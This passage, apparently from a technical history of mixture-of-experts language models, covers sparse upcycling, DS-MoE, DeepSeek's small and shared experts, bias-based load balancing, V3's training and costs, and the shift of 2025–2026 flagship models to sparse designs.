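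The same sentence in *OLMoE* lists Gemini 1.5 without that qualification, because Google had announced in February 2024 that the model used a mixture of experts. Google gave neither the total nor the active parameter count. Gemini 1.5 was the first leading closed model whose developer confirmed the design.

When the field adopted experts therefore depends on what counts as evidence. The date is early 2023 at the latest if the reports about GPT-4 are right, December 2023 if the evidence must be a popular open model, and February 2024 if it must be a closed developer's own confirmation. The year's difference matters for explaining the delay because, if GPT-4 was sparse, OpenAI had committed its most expensive model to experts while Meta was still training dense Llama models and citing stability. Meta's reasons would then reflect its own caution rather than a limit that every laboratory faced.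 Secrecy also skews the record toward failures, since a company has more reason to hide a design that works than one that failed.

### How sparse upcycling works

It is also unclear whether Mixtral itself began as a trained dense model. *OLMoE* states that it "reportedly" did, and that model would presumably be Mistral 7B, since the two have the same shape. Mistral AI's announcement reports only that it trained the experts and routers at the same time, which could be true whether Mixtral began as a dense model or was trained from scratch.

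Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, had introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Take a trained dense transformer and choose which feed-forward blocks to replace. Komatsuzaki and colleagues usually replaced half.
2. Fill each new expert layer with identical copies of the old block (32 in their standard setup), and carry over everything else, including attention and the vocabulary tables.
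3. Put a new router with random weights in front of each set of copies.
4. Resume training, with the batch size and learning-rate schedule of the original run.

The copies start out identical but receive different tokens, so their gradients differ and their weights diverge. The router can then learn from those differences.

The conversion can make the model worse at first. If the weights of the chosen experts add up to 1, as in Mixtral's router, identical copies reproduce the dense model's output exactly. But some routers apply the softmax to all the experts and then keep only the top two. With eight experts and a newly initialized router, each weight is about 1/8, so the layer's output shrinks to about a quarter, and the rest of the network has to adjust. Komatsuzaki and colleagues tried rescaling the weights to add up to 1. This helped their image models but, for reasons they could only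 guess at, hurt their language models. The initial drop in performance was also larger with more experts.

They tested the method on T5 language models and on Vision Transformers, which classify images. Raising one image model's accuracy by a percentage point took 58% of the original training time with ordinary further training, but 13% with upcycling. The upcycled T5-Base and T5-Large scored 1.5 to 2 points higher on SuperGLUE than their dense counterparts, after extra training equal to 55% and 46% of the original. Upcycling also worked better than enlarging the dense model by repeating its layers.

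The paper suggests an option for laboratories that were unsure in these years whether to train a dense or a sparse model. They could train the dense one first and convert it once progress slowed. They would risk only the compute used for the conversion, and would still have a working dense model if the experts proved unstable.

### When starting from scratch wins

The comparison above assumes that the dense model already exists, so it leaves out the compute used to train it. Komatsuzaki and colleagues also trained a sparse language model from random weights, which caught up with the upcycled one after both had trained with about 120% of the compute originally used for the dense model. For shorter training runs, upcycling was the better use of compute.

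*OLMoE* found a much earlier crossover. The researchers converted a dense model with about a billion parameters, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a sparse one with eight experts, two of which run for each token. They trained it on 610 billion more tokens, alongside an otherwise identical sparse model that started from scratch. The model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens, or 25% of the dense model's tokens, and was ahead by 600 billion. Each token takes about 1.75 times as much compute in a sparse model of this shape, so catching up took about 44% of the dense model's compute, still far below 120%.

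(Both *OLMoE* and Liew and colleagues illustrate the older figure with a larger saving: 0.4 trillion further tokens for the upcycled model would match 2.4 trillion from scratch. The original plot compares the two models after equal amounts of further training, so it doesn't support that example.)

*OLMoE* gives several possible explanations. The two groups used different kinds of transformer and different routing. The dense model had also trained for far longer than is optimal for its size, so its weights may have settled into a state that left the copies little new to learn. Adding random noise to the copies didn't help. Upcycling also carried over the dense model's initial weights and its lack of a certain normalization step, both of which made training less stable. The researchers planned to train on 5 trillion tokens, ten times as many as it took to reach the crossover, so they started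 from scratch.

Liew and colleagues looked for a rule that would cover both results. They trained dense models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, upcycled them at different points, and fitted this law:

L = A D₁^(−α₁) D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + B N^(−β) + c

D₁ is the number of tokens the dense model trained on, D₂ is the number after conversion, N is the size of the dense model and c is the loss that would always remain. The other letters are positive constants. The first factor represents the head start from dense training, so a larger D₁ lowers the loss at once. But D₁ also appears in the exponent of D₂, so the longer the dense model has trained, the more slowly the loss falls after conversion.

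The fitted constants illustrate this for a dense model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens and then converted to eight experts with two active.

| Further tokens | Loss, upcycled | Loss, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| 100 billion | 2.04 | 2.05 |
| 300 billion | 1.97 | 1.96 |

A sparse model trained from scratch would need about 20 billion tokens to reach the loss that a model converted from a dense one reaches after 10 billion. This advantage is gone by 300 billion tokens. The exact crossover is hard to place because the last two rows differ by less than the law's typical error of 0.015.

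When the dense and sparse phases are equally long, the threshold is much lower. With a dense model of 1 billion parameters, a sparse model trained from scratch does better than a converted one once each phase exceeds about 4 billion tokens, even though it has seen half as much text. With 0.1 billion parameters, the threshold is about 25 billion tokens. If no dense model exists yet, Liew and colleagues found that training one in order to convert it is always a worse use of a fixed compute budget than training either kind of model directly. This weakens the case for the hedging strategy from 2022, because a laboratory that trains a dense model first can decide later whether to convert it, but the converted model ends with a higher loss for the same compute.

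Several groups have tried to make the copies differ sooner. One method, drop-upcycling, randomly resets part of each copy. This can improve results over a long training run, but *SPRI* (2026) argues that developers with little pretraining data should keep as much of the dense model's behavior as they can, because they lack the text to relearn what a reset destroys. Another method fine-tunes separate copies on different kinds of data before joining them. *Sparse Upcycling* (2024), a later paper with the same main title as the original, cites evidence that this method's advantage over plain copying shrinks as training continues.

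### Training every expert and running a few

Upcycling trains a model densely first and sparsely afterward. *Dense Training, Sparse Inference* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced DS-MoE, which keeps training dense throughout. Every expert processes every training token, as in the 1991 mixtures, and the model skips experts only at inference.

A router trained this way would normally spread its weight over many experts, and dropping any of them would make the model worse. Pan and colleagues therefore added a loss term that favors using all experts equally over a batch while concentrating each token's weight on a few. After training, the model runs only the experts whose weight exceeds a threshold. They also used experts in the attention layers, not just the feed-forward blocks.

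| Size | Average score, dense | Average score, DS-MoE | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, DS-MoE | Parameters DS-MoE uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50.5 | 51.4 | 20.48 | 20.37 | 41% |
| 3 billion | 57.0 | 56.2 | 14.77 | 15.48 | 33% |
| 6 billion | 59.2 | 58.5 | 12.98 | 13.89 | 29% |

The paper describes the models as on par with dense ones, which is fair for the test scores but less so for perplexity. DS-MoE's perplexity was slightly better than the dense model's at the smallest size, 5% worse at 3 billion parameters and 7% worse at 6 billion. The larger models also used a smaller share of their parameters, so we can't tell from the table how much of the change came from size and how much from using a smaller share.

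DS-MoE solves a different problem from upcycling. A conventional sparse model needed 4.9 billion parameters to match the test score of the 3-billion-parameter DS-MoE model, so dense training saves memory. The 6-billion-parameter DS-MoE model also generated text 1.86 times as fast as Mistral 7B on one type of GPU. But running every expert during training gives up the saving in compute that had drawn most developers to experts. The method therefore suits a developer who trains a small model once and serves it on limited hardware, but offers little to one limited mainly by training compute.

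### Whether new models still begin dense

Upcycling was common among open models around 2024. *OLMoE* lists the Chinese model families MiniCPM and Qwen2 as examples. Later experiments suggest that the largest models are better trained from scratch, because their runs of many trillions of tokens go far beyond every measured point at which training from scratch catches up with upcycling.

The Allen Institute for AI, which built OLMoE, now trains its sparse models from scratch. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, which describes software for training sparse models with up to 1.2 trillion parameters. They cite the OLMoE test and note that copies of one block begin as the same function, whereas experts with independent random weights can specialize from the first step. They limit the conclusion to long runs and accept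 that upcycling may be worthwhile when a suitable dense model exists and the continuation is short. This reasoning comes from one developer and rests largely on a single pair of small-scale runs, so it doesn't establish what the makers of other flagship models do.

Upcycling is still used. *Marco-MoE* (2026) presents a family of open multilingual models that began as dense ones. Newer designs use many experts that are each smaller than a dense block, so a whole copy of the block no longer fits in an expert. *Marco-MoE* adapts the method by cutting the block into slices and multiplying the layer's output by the number of slices to restore the original scale.

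*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), on Nvidia's training library, describes another solution. The method cuts the dense block in two and copies each half once, making four half-size experts. It also duplicates the router's starting weights, so that the two experts chosen for a token always include one copy of each half. Together they compute exactly what the dense block did, so training can begin without the initial drop.

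*EMO* (2026) also grows a model, but in stages. It considers a single jump from one block to a large number of experts too abrupt, so it starts with a small set and adds more over time, using a scaling law to decide how many tokens to train on before each expansion.

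## DeepSeek's many small experts

In January 2024, a month after Mixtral, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a small sparse model. For each token, it runs six of 64 small experts, plus two more that process every token, whereas Mixtral runs two of eight large experts. DeepSeek kept this design in its much larger V2 and V3 later that year, and many other developers then copied V3.

### Cutting experts into pieces

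*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presented the design as a remedy for two faults in layers with only 8 or 16 experts. Each expert receives many unrelated kinds of token, so it has to store more kinds of knowledge than any one token needs. Most tokens also need some common knowledge, so several experts each store a copy of it.

To fix the first fault, the researchers raised the granularity, dividing each expert's hidden units among several smaller experts and running proportionally more of them. In the paper's example, a router that picks two of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs. After cutting each expert into four, the router picks eight of 64, and the number of possible sets is

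64! / (8! × 56!) = 4,426,165,368

Splitting each expert into four doesn't reduce what the layer can represent. A feed-forward block adds up the contributions of its hidden units, so if the router always picked the four pieces of an old expert together, the layer could compute exactly what it did before. But the 4.4 billion possible sets all draw on the same 64 experts, and we can't tell from their number whether a trained router uses many of the new sets or whether using them lowers the loss.

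One of the paper's tests suggests the count is a poor guide. The researchers kept 64 experts and ran eight for each token, but varied how many of those eight were the same for every token. The router chose the rest, so it had fewer to choose when more were fixed. The numbers of sets below are calculated from those settings.

| Experts that always run | Experts the router chooses | Possible sets | Loss on the Pile |
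|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 63 | 553 million | 1.808 |
| 2 | 6 of 62 | 61 million | 1.806 |
| 4 | 4 of 60 | 0.49 million | 1.811 |

The number of possible sets of experts fell by a factor of more than 1,000, but the loss hardly changed. The additional always-running experts may have partly made up for this reduction. Even so, the argument for small experts has to be based on measured losses, including those behind the scaling law for granularity.

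### Shared experts

The experts that always run, called shared experts, remedy the second fault. An expert that processes every token can hold the common knowledge, so the others don't each need a copy. The router scores only the remaining experts, and the layer adds the shared expert's output to theirs. Dai and colleagues credited the prototype to the 2022 work on Microsoft's DeepSpeed-MoE, which had adopted the design for engineering reasons.

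They tested the full design on models with about 2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Model | Operations per 2,000 tokens | Loss on the Pile | TriviaQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 0.2 billion parameters | 2.9 trillion | 2.060 | 4.9 |
| Switch design, 1 expert per token | 2.9 trillion | 1.881 | 8.9 |
| GShard design, 2 of 16 experts | 4.3 trillion | 1.867 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeekMoE, 1 shared and 7 of 63 small experts | 4.3 trillion | 1.808 | 16.6 |
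| GShard design, experts 1.5 times as large | 5.8 trillion | 1.808 | 15.7 |
| Dense, 16 times the feed-forward weights | 24.6 trillion | 1.806 | 16.5 |

The third and fourth rows are the fairest comparison because those two models have the same total and active parameters. The older design needed experts 1.5 times as large to match DeepSeekMoE's loss. The last row is a dense network that applies as many feed-forward weights to every token as DeepSeekMoE stores in its experts. The researchers treated its performance as the upper limit for a sparse model of this size, and DeepSeekMoE nearly reached it with about a sixth of the arithmetic. They limited that claim to this scale.

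The researchers tested shared experts and small experts separately through ablations, which add or remove one feature at a time. Making one of GShard's 16 experts shared improved most of the test scores. Splitting each expert in two, and then in four, improved the overall results each time. The evidence for small experts is stronger because the gain appeared at both steps. The researchers compared layers with and without a shared expert only when the experts were full size. With small experts, they compared one, two and four shared experts.

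In another test, DeepSeek's researchers switched off the shared expert in the trained model and ran one more routed expert in its place. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, worse than the small dense model's. The trained model relied heavily on the shared expert, as expected, since that expert had processed every token. The test didn't measure how well a model trained without a shared expert would have done.

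DeepSeek released a model with 16.4 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active. It had also trained a dense model with 6.9 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens from the same collection, so the two models make a better comparison than any available for Mixtral. The sparse model did 40% as much arithmetic as the dense one. It scored higher on TriviaQA (64.8 against 59.7) and about the same on programming, but lower on MMLU (45.0 against 48.2) and on two reading tests. Google's researchers had found much the same pattern, as had Abnar and colleagues.

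The model takes about 33 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one 40 GB GPU. Dai and colleagues stopped at quarter-size experts because even smaller ones might have run inefficiently on the hardware.

### V2 and the cost of memory

DeepSeek V2 followed in May 2024, with 236 billion total parameters and 21 billion active. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 reused the expert layer and a compressed form of attention called multi-head latent attention, both of which had been validated in V2.

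The second design makes sparse models cheaper to serve, though it isn't itself a form of sparsity. Ordinary attention with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer's KV cache. V3 stores 576 and reconstructs the keys and values from them. A server can then hold many more users' conversations in the same memory, which helps because a sparse model needs many users at once to keep its experts busy.

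### Balancing with a bias

DeepSeek's first two sparse models used balancing losses of the kind introduced with GShard. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote that giving such a loss a small weight leaves a few experts with most of the tokens, while giving it a large weight makes its gradient interfere with learning to predict text.

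Their alternative gives each expert a bias, a number that starts at zero and that gradient descent never touches. It works in four steps:

1. The router gives each expert a score between 0 and 1 for the token.
2. It adds each expert's bias to its score and selects the experts with the highest sums.
3. It weights the selected experts' outputs by their original scores, without the bias.
4. After the batch, it lowers the bias of every expert that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of every expert that received fewer, always by the same small amount.

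Suppose a layer has three experts, each token uses one, and every batch contains the same nine tokens with these scores:

| Tokens | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 7 to 9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

An even share is three tokens per expert, but expert A has the highest score for all nine. The next table follows three updates of 0.1. (Wang and colleagues used 0.001, which would take far longer.)

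| Batch | Biases of A, B and C | Tokens received | Update after the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 | −0.1, +0.1, +0.1 |
| 2 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 6, 3, 0 | −0.1, 0, +0.1 |
| 3 | −0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 6, 3, 0 | −0.1, 0, +0.1 |
| 4 | −0.3, 0.1, 0.3 | 3, 3, 3 | none |

After the first update, tokens 4 to 6 move to expert B, because 0.65 + 0.1 is more than 0.80 − 0.1. Tokens 7 to 9 move to expert C only after the third update, when C's sum reaches 0.55 and A's has dropped to 0.40. The layer then multiplies C's output by its original score of 0.25, not by 0.55.

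A balancing loss would have acted on the scores themselves. In the first batch, it would have lowered A's score for all nine tokens, including the first three, for which A is clearly the best choice. The language objective would have pushed those scores back up. Both gradients also pass through the router into the earlier layers, so the conflict affects more than the choice of expert. The bias avoids this conflict, but it sent tokens 7 to 9 to the expert with the lowest score for them.

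A simpler way to guarantee balance is to let each expert pick an equal number of tokens, as some of the 2017 translation models did. In a model that predicts the next token, this leaks the answer, because whether an expert picks a token depends on later tokens. Wang and colleagues calculated that a nine-layer model with 16 experts could leak 50 bits per token this way, enough to identify the next token. To avoid this leak, their method updates the biases using only past batches.

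In their tests, the bias gave much better balance and slightly better predictions. The last two columns show how far the busiest expert's load exceeded an even share.

| Total parameters | Perplexity, balancing loss | Perplexity, bias | Excess load, balancing loss | Excess load, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9.56 | 9.50 | 72% | 4% |
| 3 billion | 7.97 | 7.92 | 52% | 4% |

DeepSeek repeated the comparison before training V3, using a model with 229 billion parameters trained on 578 billion tokens. The version with the bias did better on eight of ten measures, tied on one and did worse on MMLU (67.2 against 68.3).

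A further experiment in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* casts doubt on the usual explanation for these gains. DeepSeek's balancing loss applied to each sequence separately, so even a text consisting entirely of code had to use all the experts about equally. The bias only has to balance the whole batch, so code can go mostly to a few experts while other texts use the rest. To separate the effect of using a bias from the effect of balancing over the whole batch, DeepSeek tried a balancing loss that also applied to the whole batch.

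| Total parameters | Loss per sequence | Loss per batch | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.258 | 2.253 | 2.253 |
| 3 billion | 2.085 | 2.080 | 2.080 |

The batch-wide loss did exactly as well as the bias. In these small models, the benefit came from balancing over more text, and the competing gradient did no measurable harm. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still gives interference from that gradient as the reason for using a bias. The bias remains attractive because it is simple and balances the load well. V3 combined it with a very weak per-sequence loss to prevent extreme imbalance, and dropped no tokens during training or inference.

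### Training on chips with slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export controls. The H800 has slower links between chips than the standard version, a serious handicap for a sparse model with its experts spread over many chips. In V3, communication would have taken about as long as computation, so the GPUs could have spent half their time waiting.

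The first countermeasure capped the number of machines each token can be sent to at four. Each expert layer in V3 has 256 routed experts, spread over eight machines of eight GPUs each, and runs eight of them per token. Eight experts picked at random would be on about 5.3 machines on average. The router instead adds up the two highest expert scores on each machine, keeps the four machines with the highest totals, and picks the eight experts from those. Each token crosses the slow network between machines once per machine, then reaches its experts over links within the machine that are about three times as fast.

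DeepSeek hid most of the remaining delay with a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass of one group of examples with the backward pass of another. While one group's tokens are in transit, the GPU computes on the other group. DeepSeek still reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units for moving data, which left 112 for computation.

The third measure was to do most of the matrix multiplication in 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles its speed compared with 16-bit ones and shrinks the data sent to the experts. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, so software has to rescale the numbers to fit the available range, and one unusually large number can leave only a few distinct values for all the others. DeepSeek rescaled in small groups (128 numbers at a time for the data passing through the network), so an outlier reduces precision only in its own group. The company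 kept higher precision for the router, attention and a few other sensitive parts. In trial runs on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

Serving V3 also takes many GPUs. DeepSeek's smallest unit for generating text had 320, each holding one expert per layer. Users' requests are spread less evenly across the experts than training data, so DeepSeek kept extra copies of the busiest experts and regularly updated which ones it copied. Even at this scale, each expert usually processed no more than 256 tokens at a time, and the chips spent more time reading memory than computing.

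### What $5.6 million paid for

V3 has 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them active, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reported these costs:

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

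The $5.6 million total uses an assumed rental rate for GPUs, so it isn't what DeepSeek paid for its cluster. It covers only the final run, since DeepSeek excluded earlier research and trial runs, and it also leaves out staff. Four trial runs of the 229-billion-parameter test model alone would have taken about 9% as much arithmetic as V3's pretraining, by the usual estimate from active parameters and tokens. The total is therefore a plausible price for repeating the final run with the method already worked out, but far too low for developing V3.

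DeepSeek reported that the run had no irrecoverable loss spikes and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. This was important evidence that a very large sparse model could train smoothly, because Meta had chosen a dense design for Llama 3 five months earlier to maximize stability.

DeepSeek also compared V3 with the largest Llama 3.1 model, before either had any post-training.

| Test | Llama 3.1, 405 billion (dense) | V3, 37 billion active |
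|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| Bits per byte on the Pile (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |

By the same estimate, V3 took about a twelfth of Llama's compute. Sparsity accounts for only part of that saving. V3's biggest leads are in math and programming, and DeepSeek had increased the share of both in its training text. Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text and clearly better at reading comprehension. Still, a laboratory deciding what to build next could see that a sparse model competed with the best open dense model using a small fraction of the compute.

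### How much was new

Most parts of DeepSeek's design had precedents. Shazeer and colleagues had used over 100,000 small experts in 2017, though each token still used only four. Shared experts came from DeepSpeed-MoE. V3's bias rule is close to one that Bengio, Léonard and Courville suggested in 2013 for units that are rarely on. V3's limit on machines was adapted from a similar one in V2.

DeepSeek's own contributions were narrower. It split experts into smaller ones and ran proportionally more of them, used the bias to select experts but not to weight their outputs, and showed, for what it said was the first time, that 8-bit training works in a very large model. V3 mainly combined known ideas, and DeepSeek's larger achievement was making everything work together unusually well. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, describes how hardware limits shaped each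 design decision. DeepSeek also published the weights, the settings and the GPU hours, so other developers could copy the design without repeating the search for it.

### What the later models kept

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that DeepSeek previewed in April 2026. The company announced V4.1-Flash on 10 September (DeepSeek, 2026). The newest model on its list of releases is an October update of V4.1-Flash that changed only the weights.

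| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 16.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 17% | 6 of 64 | 2 |
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 8 of 256 | 1 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 | 1 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output | 1.4% and 2.9% | 6 of 384 | 1 |

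V4 kept the shared expert, the bias and the weak per-sequence loss, but it did not continue the trend toward smaller experts. V4-Pro has the same width as V3, but its experts have 3,072 hidden units instead of 2,048, and each token uses fewer of them. DeepSeek also removed the limit on how many machines a token can be sent to, after redesigning how it divides the model among chips. V4 also has experts in the first three layers, which were dense in V3, but it assigns tokens to those experts by a fixed rule, much like the HASH method in DeepMind's 2022 study.

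V4 did not train as smoothly as V3. Its loss spiked repeatedly, and DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while, but two other measures worked. One caps the values inside each expert. The other chooses experts using a slightly older copy of the network's parameters, which breaks the feedback between the router and the layers it serves. The second measure adds about 20% to the training time while it is on, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a spike. The company wrote that it doesn't fully understand why either measure works.

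V4.1-Flash changed more outside the expert layers than inside them. Its new encoder-decoder structure is why input and output tokens use different numbers of parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also describes new versions of sparse attention and a lookup memory. The expert layers still use bias-based balancing, but vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* explains that image tokens now have a separate set of biases so that they don't compete with text for the same experts.

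## How sparse models became the norm in 2025 and 2026

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, the leading downloadable models from Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba were still dense. Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters, Mistral Large 2 had 123 billion and Qwen2.5 had 72 billion. Within a year all three companies had replaced them with sparse models, and OpenAI had released one too.

### Meta's change of course

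Meta reversed course most sharply. In April 2025, less than nine months after defending Llama 3's dense design on grounds of stability, it released two sparse Llama 4 models. The larger one, Llama 4 Maverick, stores 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion per token, so it does about 1/24 as much arithmetic on each token as the largest Llama 3 model.

Meta said in its announcement that it chose sparse models because they take less compute to train and run, and perform better than dense models given the same training compute. Artetxe and colleagues at Meta had reported much the same in 2021. Meta is not known to have explained whether it had resolved its earlier concern about stability.

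Meta had probably decided to use experts in Llama 4 before it saw DeepSeek's V3. V3 came out only about 100 days before Llama 4, which left little time to redesign a model and then train it on trillions of tokens. Llama 4 Maverick also doesn't look like a copy of V3. It alternates dense layers with expert layers, and each expert layer has one shared expert and 128 routed ones, of which each token uses one. Apart from the shared expert, this is close to what Clark and colleagues recommended in 2022. V3 runs eight much smaller routed experts per token.

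Meta has continued to build sparse models. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active.

### The flagships, one by one

Alibaba's Qwen3 followed Llama 4 by about three weeks. The *Qwen3 model card* lists both dense and sparse versions. The largest model is sparse, and the largest dense one has 32 billion parameters. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model with a trillion parameters, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The model was never OpenAI's flagship, but it is the clearest evidence that the company builds sparse models.

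Mistral AI, which had made sparse models popular, went back to a dense design for its flagship after Mixtral, and Mistral Large 3 was its first mixture of experts since that series, according to dsebastien in *Mistral Large 3*. The model has 675 billion total parameters, of which 41 billion are active, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025).

The table takes most of its figures from the developers' own reports and model cards, including *GLM-5* from the Chinese developer Z.ai, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* and the Qwen3.8 card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team. (Meituan is a Chinese delivery company.)

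| Date | Developer | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| April 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| July 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| July 2025 | Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 9.0% |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
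| September 2025 | Meituan | LongCat-Flash | 560 billion | 27 billion on average | 4.8% |
| December 2025 | Mistral AI | Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| February 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| Early 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| June 2026 | Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | 3.0% |
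| Mid-2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| August 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% |
| October 2026 | Mistral AI | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2% |
| November 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (closed weights) | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 3.0% |

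A few rows are less certain than the rest. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported 49 billion active parameters when Mistral AI previewed the model, while *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 52 billion three weeks later. The active count for Qwen4-Max comes from one news site, Radar Digital, in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). The table stops at GLM-5 because SemiAnalysis found no active count on Z.ai's pages for the later GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3. LongCat-2.5, released in November, is the same size as its predecessor, according to Techkoll's *Meituan släpper öppna vikter till LongCat-2.5, tränad på kinesiska chip* (2026).

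### Is the active share still falling?

Mixtral used 28% of its parameters on each token. The median in the table is 4.8% for the 2025 models and 4.0% for the 2026 models, so the share is still falling, but slowly. Most of the drop happened by mid-2025. Kimi K2 used 3.2% that July, and no flagship in the table has gone below 3.0% since. Developers who started higher have since moved down, with Alibaba going from 9.4% to 3.0% and Z.ai from 9.0% to 5.4%. Meta and Moonshot AI moved up a little.

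Other sparse models of 2026 vary more in the share of their parameters they use. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that uses 4.2% of its 314 billion parameters, and the 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses about 6%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 10%, according to Best AI Roundup's *MoonshotAI*. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash uses the smallest share of these, 1.4% for input and 2.9% for output.

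The active share is also a crude measure, as Kimi K3 illustrates. Moonshot AI describes K3 as sparser than K2, and for the experts this is true. K3 runs 16 of 896 experts per token (1.8%), while K2 runs eight of 384 (2.1%). Yet K3's active share is higher. The reason is that K3 shortens each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the routed experts process it, which halves the size of every expert. If each expert has three matrices, the 16 chosen experts in all 92 expert layers hold about 49 billion weights, less than half of the 104 billion active ones. Attention, the shared experts and other parts that run for every token account for the rest. (The same calculation for all 896 experts gives 2.7 trillion weights, which fits the stated total.)

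Some developers now seem to see less to gain from adding experts. LongCat-Flash had 512 ordinary experts per layer and 256 "zero-computation" ones, according to LMSYS (2025). A zero-computation expert returns its input unchanged, so the model can use less compute on easy tokens. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) puts the active parameters at 18.6 to 31.3 billion, depending on the token. LongCat-2.0 reportedly has fewer experts, although its model card doesn't give a number.

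According to the card, 135 billion of LongCat-2.0's parameters, about 8%, are in a table of vectors for short runs of tokens, known as n-gram embeddings. The model looks up only a few rows for each token, so the table adds a lot of storage but hardly any arithmetic. Meituan says this works better than a pure mixture of experts of equal size under two conditions, the first being that expert sparsity "has crossed the sweet spot," but the card includes no measurements to support this. Alibaba has done something similar. The Next Web's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a preview of the Qwen4 design, and Vultr, which hosts the model, lists 51 billion parameters of n-gram embeddings on top of the 125 billion.

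A shortage of training text could set another limit. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that sparse models overfit more than dense ones when their training text repeats. Its largest sparse model had only 8.5 billion parameters, so how much this matters for flagship models is unclear.

### Phones, laptops and the remaining dense models

Dense models remain in use mainly where memory is scarce. A sparse model that stores 20 times as many parameters as it uses for each token makes little sense on a phone. Codersera reports that only the larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family have experts, which implies that the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions are dense.

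The exception for laptops and desktops is getting weaker. On 4 December 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as designed for local use. At four bits per parameter, its weights take 17.5 GB and fit on a consumer GPU with 24 GB. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba had released Qwen3.8-27B four months earlier. The single number in that name suggests a dense model. The two models need similar amounts of memory, but the dense one reads about nine times as many weights for every token it generates, which makes it noticeably slower for a single user.

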